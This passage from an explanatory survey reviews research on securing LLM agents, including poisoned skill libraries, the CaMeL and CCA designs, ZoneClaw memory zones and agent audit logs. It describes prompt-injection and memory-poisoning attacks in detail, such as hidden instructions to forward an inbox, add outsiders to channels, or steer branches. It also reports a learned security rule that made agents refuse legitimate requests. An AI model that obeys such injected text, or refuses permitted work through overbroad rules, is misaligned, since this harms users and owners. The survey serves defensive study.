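*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an unsafe success becomes a lasting skill, testing 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for learning skills. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine related harmless tasks, then three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks. In one example, a user has a coding agent write a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and asks it to save this as the standard method. Later, another user asks only for the standard scripts.

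All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Fifteen of the 21 combinations completed more harmless tasks than agents that saved nothing, so a developer who measured only usefulness would choose some of the riskier methods.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This suggests that skill learning causes much less harm when nobody supplies bad examples. However, in a smaller experiment on two of the combinations, harm was 16% with no malicious tasks, so the size of the risk without an attacker remains uncertain. Just three malicious tasks raised harm to 35% in that experiment.

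### A defence that learned too broad a rule

An agent can learn a bad procedure from a failure too. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) is a program that learns security rules for an agent. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, SED writes a rule against that action, stores the rule and retrieves it for similar tasks.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested SED in a simulated Slack workspace, with an agent based on the open-weight model Nemotron. They hid an instruction in content the agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified this as harmful. SED should then have written a rule against membership changes that come from untrusted content, but it often wrote one against membership changes in general.

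Noor and Jiang then froze SED's memory and gave the agent five legitimate requests to add or invite people. They repeated the whole experiment ten times. The comparison agent's SED had learned from a different attack.

| | Without the membership attack | After one membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership requests completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one such request refused | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
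| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

With the new rule in place, hidden instructions succeeded in none of 60 attempts, so a developer who tested only attacks would have kept it. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, so the size of the drop in completed requests is uncertain. Later harmless work brought the rate back to 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

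The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did so in 16 attempts each, so SED had nothing to learn from. But restrictive rules could also arise without an attacker, because SED's judge sometimes wrongly flagged legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened. They tested only one defence and one kind of request, so other self-learning defences might generalise better or worse.

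### Checks before saving

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to keep the rule narrow. One gives SED a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack, so that it can learn the difference. The other automatically checks whether the proposed rule is missing a condition about who made the request, and tries the rule on eight invented legitimate requests. If the rule is too broad, SED gets two attempts to narrow it while still detecting the original attack.

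| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no check | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the automatic check | 88% | 60% |

Both checks blocked every hidden instruction, and neither was clearly better. The agent sometimes refused legitimate requests that the rule explicitly allowed, a problem that reviewing the rule alone would not reveal.

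For skills, Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, which uses a language model to review each skill before the agent saves it. A second step can delete or narrow the unsafe parts but can't add anything. SafeEvolve also ranks skills by usefulness and risk, and retires those linked to harm. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP replays harmless tasks before it accepts a repair. The table shows results for OpenClaw in the new session, averaged over two learning methods:

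| Protection | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same process, judging only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but it also removed steps that harmless tasks needed. Its lead over SecureClaw in preventing harm was one task in 150, and SecureClaw's agents completed far more of their work. These figures support checking skills but don't show that SafeEvolve is the best way to do it. None of these experiments tested human review, and a human reviewer would have to read code as well as plain sentences.

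### Tests on tasks that should be refused

The automatic check on SED uses legitimate requests because a security rule is likely to be too strict. A skill or workflow is more likely to be too permissive, so it needs to be tested on tasks that the agent should refuse. The shop could test each revised refund procedure on a request without a photo and on a £45 refund, and reject any revision that paid either without approval.

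Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests before a change takes effect, but they did not measure how many bad changes this would stop. Their before-and-after tests show that it could work for large changes, such as a fall in refusals from 99% to 54%. *Skill-V* (2026) tests each update before accepting it, but its evaluation measured performance at household tasks and online shopping, not safety. An agent using the third version of the refund procedure could pass such a test.

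### Version history and rollback

Shao and colleagues also recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself and a tested way to return to an earlier version, but they did not measure the effect of either. The closest result is that SafeEvolve's agent retrieved unsafe skills in 8.7% of tasks when skills were retired and 17.3% when they were not. *Always-On Agents* reports that skill libraries generally lack testing before reuse and rollback after harm.

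Rollback works only if someone knows which version was still safe. In the refund experiment, tests every ten rounds narrowed the sudden change to a short period. With only one test at the end, an owner would have had to search all 100 rounds or discard everything the agent had learned. As with poisoned memories, the history must also record which skills were derived from which. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an attack in which the agent imitates a planted skill and saves the copy under a new name. Rollback also cannot undo past actions, so restoring the shop's first refund procedure would not recover money already paid out under the third.

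## CaMeL: a planner that does not read untrusted text

Rollback can't undo a payment, so it is better to stop a bad one before it happens. Many of the defences covered so far try to recognise hostile text or suspicious actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which instead separates planning from reading. Its planner decides what the agent will do before the agent opens any email, web page or file.

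The programmer Simon Willison had proposed a simpler version, the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL extends it. CaMeL has three main parts:

- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
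- The reader is a second language model, which extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools, and the planner never sees its answers.
- The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the program. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and it checks these tags against a policy before every tool call.

Like Soar's checks on a language model's proposals, the interpreter's checks don't depend on another model's judgement.

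### Sending Bob a document

In Willison's example, taken from the CaMeL paper, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. A simplified version of the planner's program would be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
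address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes that says to forward the user's whole inbox to an outsider. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the notes also chooses the next action, so it may follow the instruction. In CaMeL, only the reader sees the instruction. The reader may be misled, but it can only return a wrong title or address. The program has no line that forwards the inbox, so this part of the attack fails even without a policy.

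The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker. Willison's original pattern had this weakness. CaMeL's interpreter tracks that the address came from the notes, and a policy can allow emails only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the user must approve the email before the agent sends it.

The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the title, so that Bob receives the payroll file. A check on the recipient would not catch this, because Bob is a trusted contact. The designer would need another policy that allows the agent to send a document only to people who have permission to read it.

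These checks also interrupt the user when nobody has attacked the agent. If Bob has a new address, for example, the user has to approve it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people must write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approving requests.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the main guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. It can be written in two lines:

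program: *π* = *P*(*u*, *e*)

tool calls: *π*(*d*)

Here *P* is the planner, *u* the user's request, *e* the tool descriptions and *d* everything the tools return. An attacker who controls part of *d* can change the values in the program and which of its branches runs, but cannot add a branch. Each call also goes ahead only if the policy allows it with those particular values.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

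- The request is trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this among the gaps to close before companies deploy the system. If a user clicks one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, the company's text becomes part of the request, and the planner reads it.
- The tool descriptions are trustworthy, which a compromised plugin would violate.
- The interpreter tracks every value correctly.
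- The policies forbid what the owner would want them to forbid.

The guarantee also protects only against outside influence. A planner that misunderstands the request, or that acquired a harmful aim in training, can write a harmful program even without an attacker.

### What can still go wrong

False information can do harm without changing the plan. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, fake reviews will make the summary misleading, and no sensible policy would stop the agent from showing it. An attacker can also make false content look like trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks of this kind succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading defences for agents, compared with at most 0.7% for hidden instructions.

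A program can also reveal a secret without copying it. If an agent sends an email only when an account holds more than £10,000, the recipient learns something about the balance from whether the email arrives. CaMeL blocks this simple case, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that its tracking misses some information carried by the branch a program does not take. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and each attempt can reveal a little more through whether the policy stopped it. No proof covers CaMeL's tracking as a whole. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter has computer-checked proofs.

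The design is least suited to tasks where the agent must read something to know what to do. If the notes say that Bob wants a printed copy, an ordinary agent can look for a courier, but CaMeL can do that only if the planner anticipated the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on harmless tasks in their tests came from committing to a plan too early.

An extreme case is a request to read a file and follow its instructions. In two of Garby and colleagues' test runs without policies, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The attack succeeded. The file could not add a branch, but the existing branches already covered every tool.

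### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and other colleagues, has 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. It combines these tasks with attacks hidden in tool outputs, and measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds.

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests largely support the claim that it stops attacks, but show that it greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's released code to run on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 under the rival defence.

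Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 runs with each model. With policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. Researchers with a competing system did both reruns, and other policies might have blocked fewer legitimate tasks.

Garby and colleagues also show that planning before reading is enough to stop the attack in 97 of 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In those 97, the attack needs a tool call that the program for the task would never contain, such as a payment when the user asked only for a summary of transactions. In the other 47, the program contains a call that the attacker could misuse, as in the example with Bob's address.

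CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful attacks, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a file, which the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to prevent such attacks. The other was wrongly scored as a success because the agent quoted a hotel review that mentioned the attacker's preferred hotel. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports the same scoring error with a different defence, although the agent had booked the right hotel.

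The newest models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks so well that these attacks no longer show how much a defence adds. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), none of 20 banking attacks succeeded against undefended Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash. But Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks during these attacks, so an attacker could still stop its work.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore generated new cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of them without a defence. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but the agent completed 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, the filter that Dash and colleagues tested on memory attacks, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. Given these figures, many owners would prefer PromptArmor. However, it missed most of the politely worded attacks in Torres and colleagues' experiments, so a determined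 attacker would probably succeed more than 7.5% of the time.

CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower on AgentDojo than defences based on prompts or filters. Using a smaller model as the reader can save some of this time, since the reader's job is easier than the planner's. Willison adds that the reader could run on the user's computer, so that the company providing the planner never receives the user's documents.

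The drop in task completion under CaMeL may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

### Plans for an agent that uses a screen

Planning in advance is harder when an agent works by clicking on a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write one large program covering what the agent might find on the screen. These programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models working without this restriction.

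The many branches give an attacker more ways to misdirect the program. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, a misleading image or a fake cookie notice causes the reader to report wrongly that a condition holds. The program then follows the branch the planner wrote for cases where the condition really does hold, and clicks the attacker's link. A policy helps little here because code can check an action with a clear meaning, such as "send an email to this address", but "click at this position" could mean almost anything.

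### The guarantee does not carry over between agents

In many systems, one agent delegates tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be unsafe even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In one example, one agent coordinates the work, another reads a database of job applicants, and a third sends messages. The user asks for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator correctly treats the database's contents as untrusted, but then includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database leads that planner to plan an extra email to an outsider.

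Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends each agent a written request and a separate set of values that its planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any request that contains text derived from a tool's output. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks per model and no policies:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
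| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded when CaMeL ran in each agent crossed between agents in this way. The attack success rates are low partly because these attacks were not designed to exploit the weakness. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL in each agent.

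### Cognitive Control Architecture

An agent that can add steps as it learns more would avoid many of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks. In *Cognitive Control Architecture (CCA)*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a defence that allows this, which they have since renamed SIEVE.

CCA also starts with a plan based only on the user's request. The plan is a graph in which each node is a tool call, and the connections show the permitted order. It also states where each value should come from. But the agent then works normally, reading untrusted text and choosing its next action as it goes. Before each action, code checks whether the graph allows it and whether its values have the expected source. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, CCA calculates a score:

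score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × trust in the source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Relevance measures how closely the action's description and stated reason match the user's goal. A language model rates how necessary the action is. Trust and risk were fixed values in the tests, with risk ranging up to 1.0 for a money transfer. CCA approves actions that score at least 0.5 and adds them to the graph. It blocks the rest, and the agent has to propose something else.

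On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, CCA reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 12.0% to 0.3%. The agent completed 87.6% of harmless tasks, compared with 89.7% without a defence. CCA used an average of 3,857 tokens, compared with 12,772 for MELON, a defence that reruns tasks to check the agent's actions. CCA also completed a much larger share of tasks than CaMeL, but the reruns of CaMeL used different models, so the comparison is inexact.

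CCA's protection is less certain, because the final decision depends mostly on one model's rating. If the model rates an unplanned money transfer above about 0.71 for necessity, CCA approves it even if every other part of the score is zero. The model also receives the output of the previous tool, which may contain the attacker's text. When Liang and colleagues removed the necessity rating in a test with Kimi K2, the attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 5.0%. They used AgentDojo's existing attacks, none of which targeted this rating. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a similar defence and also does not test it against attacks designed to defeat it.

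The request about Bob shows how the two designs differ:

| Situation | CaMeL | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| The notes tell the agent to forward the inbox | The program has no such step | The agent may propose it, and the score decides |
| The notes give a false address for Bob | A policy can stop the email or ask the user | The check passes if the graph expects the address to come from the notes |
| Bob wants a printed copy | The agent fails unless the planner anticipated this | The agent can propose a new step, and the score decides |

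An owner could combine the two approaches by requiring a fixed plan for payments and allowing new steps for work that is easy to undo. The online shop's refunds would suit a fixed plan, because each takes the same few steps and the customer's email need only supply details such as the order number. The shop would still need its rule about the original card.

### From benchmarks to working systems

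The evaluations of both designs used benchmarks, so they don't show how well owners would write policies or how carefully users would answer the agent's questions. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a wider family of designs that give up the ability to perform arbitrary tasks in exchange for security. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes using CaMeL's principle in company systems and keeping a record of each attempted injection and how the system blocked it.

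A company that adds long-term memory to a system like CaMeL must also keep untrusted notes away from the planner. If the planner received its memory automatically, as the model in Hermes does, a false note saved last month could affect the program it writes today, even if it had read no new emails. ZoneClaw applies the same separation of trusted instructions from untrusted data to an agent's memory.

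## ZoneClaw: memory with levels of authority

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from its planner during a single task. An agent like OpenClaw reloads editable memory files at the start of each session, so it must also guard against untrusted text it read in earlier sessions. In *ZoneClaw*, published in October 2026, Haokai Ma and colleagues at the National University of Singapore propose a design that lets the agent remember what outsiders tell it, but allows a remembered claim to guide the agent's actions only after the claim passes a check.

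### A harmless convention in memory

The researchers' first test involved no attack. They gave 30 office tasks from the Workspace-Bench benchmark to an OpenClaw agent based on GPT-5.5. They also placed in its memory a writing convention that suitable documents should include a short review of risks and assumptions, though none of the tasks required one.

| What the agent received | Tasks in which it added the review | Quality criteria met |
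|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0 of 30 | 46.4% |
| Convention in memory | 14 of 30 | 43.5% |
| Convention in memory, and a user instruction that overrode it | 0 of 30 | 48.1% |
| Convention in memory, and a policy in memory against unrequested additions | 4 of 30 | 47.3% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that in a flat memory, where all entries have the same standing, a claim gains authority over later work just by being remembered. An owner who had saved this convention would want the agent to follow it, but the memory file doesn't record whether a convention came from the owner or from a stranger's email. The user's instruction and the contrary policy both worked, but an owner would have to foresee the unwanted behaviour before writing either.

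### Three zones and four roles

ZoneClaw divides the agent's memory files into three zones:

- The policy zone holds the owner's rules, including what each zone means. No part of the agent can edit it.
- The trusted zone holds facts the owner has confirmed, approved contacts and procedures, and claims that have passed a check. The agent may use them to fill in details that a request leaves out.
- The untrusted zone holds claims from emails, websites and other outside content, each with its source. The agent keeps them for reference only.

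Four roles share the work. Each has its own context and its own set of tools:

| Role | Memory it receives | Memory it may change | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Policy, trusted | None | Divides the user's request into tasks and delegates them |
| Observer | Notes on tools from the trusted zone, untrusted | Untrusted | Reads outside content and records claims, but takes no outward action |
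| Gatekeeper | All three zones | Trusted | Decides which claims to promote from untrusted to trusted |
| Executor | Policy, trusted | None | Carries out the task, for example by sending an email |

This division applies the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system has only the rights its job requires. It also draws on Kenneth Biba's integrity model, which MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) describes. Biba gave every program *s* and every file *o* an integrity level *i*. His strictest policy has two main rules:

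*s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*)

*s* may change *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*)

A trusted program therefore can't read untrusted data, and an untrusted program can't change trusted data. ZoneClaw's planner, observer and executor fit these rules, but its gatekeeper reads untrusted claims and writes to trusted memory. The gatekeeper is closer to Biba's looser "ring" policy, which lets a program read data at any level but makes it responsible for checking what it reads. MITRE adds that someone must then verify the program, but nobody can verify a language model's judgement in that sense.

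### From a forum post to a later answer

In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks the agent to review a discussion on a software developers' forum. The discussion contains three useful facts about how the software retries failed jobs. It also contains an attacker's claim that the official documentation has moved to a new address. The claim has to cross three boundaries before it can do harm:

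1. Persistence: the observer records the claim in the untrusted zone, with the forum as its source. The attacker's text is now in the agent's memory.
2. Authority: the gatekeeper compares the claim with the policy and the trusted memory. If nothing there supports the move, the claim stays where it is. The gatekeeper can still promote the facts about retries.
3. Action: in a new session, the user asks how to configure retries. The planner and executor receive only the policy and trusted zones, so they have no reason to consult the attacker's site.

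The official documentation recommends a limited number of retries, while the attacker's version recommends unlimited retries. Without a defence, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's advice in all 30 trials, but it never did so with ZoneClaw.

### Results in 480 trials

The other scenarios work similarly. An email claims that outgoing messages must also go to a second address, a chat post names an extra channel for status updates, and a seller's listing names a different shop as the place to buy a product. The agent read the content at the user's request in half the trials and as part of a scheduled background job in the other half. Each scenario also included three harmless facts that the agent needed later, so a defence could not succeed by making the agent remember nothing.

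The table combines the results for four models, with 120 trials per scenario:

| Scenario | Attack succeeded, no defence | Attack succeeded, ZoneClaw | Useful work done, no defence | Useful work done, ZoneClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 109 | 0 | 114 | 117 |
| Workplace chat | 94 | 0 | 119 | 114 |
| Developer forum | 111 | 6 | 9 | 113 |
| Marketplace | 58 | 0 | 60 | 114 |
| All | 372 | 6 | 302 | 458 |

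An attack counted as successful only if the agent sent the extra message or adopted the attacker's source in its answer. In the forum and marketplace scenarios, a successful attack also made the answer wrong, which is why the undefended agent did so little useful work there.

All six remaining successes came from the forum scenario with Qwen3.7-Plus, where the attack worked in one trial in five. The overall rate of about 1% therefore understates the risk for some combinations of model and task. The trials cover only attacks that pass through memory, so they don't show how well ZoneClaw resists an instruction that takes effect in the same session that the agent reads it.

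Ma and colleagues compared ZoneClaw with four existing defences. The table shows successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, out of 30 per scenario, and useful work out of 120:

| Defence | Email | Chat | Forum | Marketplace | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 28 | 30 | 18 | 71 |
| Watcher | 8 | 26 | 22 | 26 | 67 |
| ClawGuard | 0 | 28 | 29 | 15 | 66 |
| MELON | 18 | 27 | 29 | 23 | 67 |
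| PrivSep | 1 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 67 |
| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 114 |

ClawGuard, which checks actions, stopped every email attack but almost none of the chat attacks. An email address outside the company looks suspicious, whereas the attacker's chat channel looked like an ordinary internal one. Choosing a documentation site doesn't look like a dangerous action either. ZoneClaw's gatekeeper could compare these claims with the channels and sources the owner had already approved. However, the researchers had to adapt the other defences to OpenClaw's memory, and the original versions might do better on the attacks they were built for.

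To find out which parts of ZoneClaw matter, the researchers removed them one at a time in 60 trials with Claude:

| Version | False claim reached trusted memory | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 50 |
| No distinction between zones | 58 | 39 |
| Every claim promoted automatically | 59 | 34 |
| Gatekeeper judges claims without seeing trusted memory | 46 | 5 |
| Full ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 |

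A gatekeeper that was given only the claim and its source let most false claims through, although the executor then refused to act on many of them. The protection therefore depends heavily on having something to compare a claim with. It may be weaker for a new owner whose trusted memory is nearly empty, just as Letta was most vulnerable in its first sessions.

### Attackers who know the design

The researchers also tested two attacks that used full knowledge of ZoneClaw's prompts and promotion criteria. These attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 trials without a defence and in none of 30 with ZoneClaw, though with so few trials the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The trials used the email scenario with Claude, not the forum scenario with Qwen, where ZoneClaw was weakest. Attacks that a model adapts automatically, as in MemoryDojo, would be a harder test.

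Repetition didn't help the attacker against ZoneClaw either. In three runs of ten sessions each, the attacker repeated the false email rule in new words every session. The undefended agent obeyed it in every check after the first session, while ZoneClaw's agent never did.

### What the gatekeeper lets through

The gatekeeper is a language model that reads the attacker's claims, so it might be fooled. It might also reject everything from outside. To test for both failures, Ma and colleagues gave the agent an inbox with either three harmless facts or one attack, and ran each version 30 times. The gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts every time and never promoted the attack.

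However, this result suggests that the gatekeeper's test is looser than the paper describes. The harmless facts included a travel code and a project's code name, and probably nothing in trusted memory could have confirmed them. In one run that the paper reproduces, the gatekeeper held back the email rule because it would change how the agent sends mail. The gatekeeper seems to promote new facts that don't change the agent's behaviour, even when nothing supports them.

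A plain false statement, such as a wrong delivery date, might therefore reach the trusted zone, where it would become part of the evidence for judging later claims. None of the four scenarios tested such a statement, and statements of this kind got past Karunanidhi's filter.

Other designs leave less to a model's judgement. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) bases a memory's authority on the channel its content came through. If the agent writes a note about a web page, the note stays untrusted however the agent words it. An account number from that note can direct a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact payment. Louck used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small mathematical model of the design, with three memory entries and up to two sessions, and found no violations. The guarantee holds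 only if the system identifies each channel correctly.

Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, propose keeping anything a model writes at the lowest level until the owner raises it. Their design keeps a counter for each source. If the owner revokes a source, such as a forged invoice, its counter goes up and the system stops trusting the stored label of any summary made from that source. This could help with the copies that made poisoned memories hard to remove in MemoryDojo. However, Hu and colleagues had not yet built the system, and it would require owners to make decisions that ZoneClaw leaves to its gatekeeper. *PerMIT* (2026) reduces the number of such decisions by remembering each value the user has confirmed for a particular tool.

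### True claims that stay untrusted

If the documentation in the forum example really had moved, the gatekeeper would probably find no support for the new address, and the agent would keep using the old site until the owner confirmed the change. The 458 successful tasks provide little evidence about this problem, because the harmless information in ZoneClaw's trials consisted of facts to remember, not genuine changes to a source or procedure.

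Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, measured a related cost on MPBench, Dash and colleagues' memory benchmark. Besides the attacks, they used 249 cases in which a user explicitly asked the agent to remember something. The ranges cover four models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Requested memories that the agent later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 72–80% |
| Louck's design | 0.5–3% | 2–10% |
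| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6% | 83–86% |

Louck's own tests found no loss of legitimate work. Louck's design restricts actions but lets the agent mention untrusted memories in its answers, so the low recall may partly reflect how Li and colleagues applied it. Even so, a strict rule about sources can make an agent's memory much less useful.

SAFE-Mem, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, has five levels. From weakest to strongest, a claim can serve as a description of what someone said, a fact about a person or thing, a preference, a rule or a permission. Each claim has a kind, which is what it would do if the agent adopted it, and an authority, which is the strongest kind its source can establish. The agent may use it only at the lower of the two:

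level = min(kind, authority)

In the online shop, the claim that a customer no longer needs to send photos is a permission, but an email from outside has only the authority of a description. The agent could therefore tell an employee that the customer had said this, but it could not skip the photo. A model decides what kind of claim it is, but the authority normally comes from a record of the channel, so a wrongly labelled claim would still count as no more than a description. ZoneClaw's two levels for claims don't separate reporting a claim from acting on it, although its agent can keep the claim and its source.

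### Separation without the operating system

ZoneClaw's roles run inside one OpenClaw installation. Separate contexts and tool permissions keep them apart, and added code stops the planner from opening the untrusted file and the observer from writing anywhere except that file. The operating system doesn't enforce these limits, so an executor that could run shell commands might open the untrusted file itself if its permissions had a gap. OpenClaw's security audit found similar faults. Ma and colleagues call their system a prototype and say a production version could enforce the same rules in the storage and tools.

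Separation can also lose information that the agent needs. In one chat trial, the user told the agent to post an update immediately, without asking for approval of a draft. The planner registered this instruction, but the executor had access only to a standing rule in trusted memory that posts need confirmation, so it refused. The planner then asked the user to confirm again instead of passing on the permission. The failure involved no attacker and occurred because one part passed on too little information, as in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold. The researchers suggest passing the user's authorisation to the executor explicitly, but did not test this.

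On 30 Workspace-Bench tasks without an attack, ZoneClaw met 47.0% of the quality criteria, compared with 50.6% for the ordinary agent. With so few tasks, the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 2.2.

In the email scenario with Qwen3.7-Plus, ZoneClaw used only 7% more tokens than the undefended agent, because each role receives only the files it needs. The estimated cost rose by 74%, from 1.9 to 3.2 US cents per trial, still less than with any of the other four defences. But ZoneClaw was the slowest, taking 177 seconds instead of 78, because its roles mostly run one after another. Most of the extra time went into reading and checking new content, so an owner would notice the delay less when the agent reads email in the background than when waiting for an answer.

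## What an agent's records let an auditor reconstruct

ZoneClaw's checks come before the agent acts. An auditor starts after it has acted and has to work out why from whatever records remain.

Suppose the online shop discovers that its agent refunded £45 for a kettle without the required photo. The agent's written reason is that the customer had sent one. The shop may have three records of the case:

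| Record | In this case | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | The payment service's entry, with amount, time and card | The refund went out | Why the agent paid it |
| Which stored items and rules were in play | The full prompt, the notes the agent retrieved, and the refund rules in force that day | What information the model had, and which checks ran | Whether a particular note changed the decision |
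| What the model wrote about its reasons | "The customer has sent a photo" | The model wrote this sentence | Whether it is true, and whether it influenced the refund |

A list of retrieved notes is better evidence than the memory store itself, since a store can hold text that never reaches the agent, as in MemoryDojo. A retrieved note may also have had no effect, which the auditor can test by running the decision again with and without it:

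effect of the note = P(refund | note in prompt) − P(refund | note removed)

A model's answers vary, so estimating each probability takes several runs. If the agent pays in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, the note very probably influenced the decision. The test requires the exact prompt and the same version of the model, so auditors can't run it once the developer withdraws that version.

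### What a record must contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and derive what the record needs. They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action, *c* the context in which it happened, *ν* the finding that it complied with a policy or violated it, *r* the person or component responsible, and *σ* the protection of the record against changes. Each element leads to one requirement:

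- Action recoverability: the log holds every action that matters to a policy, in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that mentions a refund but not the amount fails this test.
- Lifecycle coverage: the log also shows retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers. An email may look acceptable until the auditor learns that the system had blocked an earlier version of it.
- Policy checkability: the log contains the information each rule refers to.
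- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can trace an action back through tools and other agents to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity: the auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the log.

Policy checkability is the easiest to overlook. To check the shop's rule on approving refunds above £30, an auditor needs the amount, the approver's identity, and the times of approval and payment. If the log doesn't record who approved the refund, the auditor cannot decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues therefore allow "undecidable" as a third finding, besides "comply" and "violate". A missing approval entry is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the refund or the system failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that marking the start and end of each phase could help, but they treat the problem as open.

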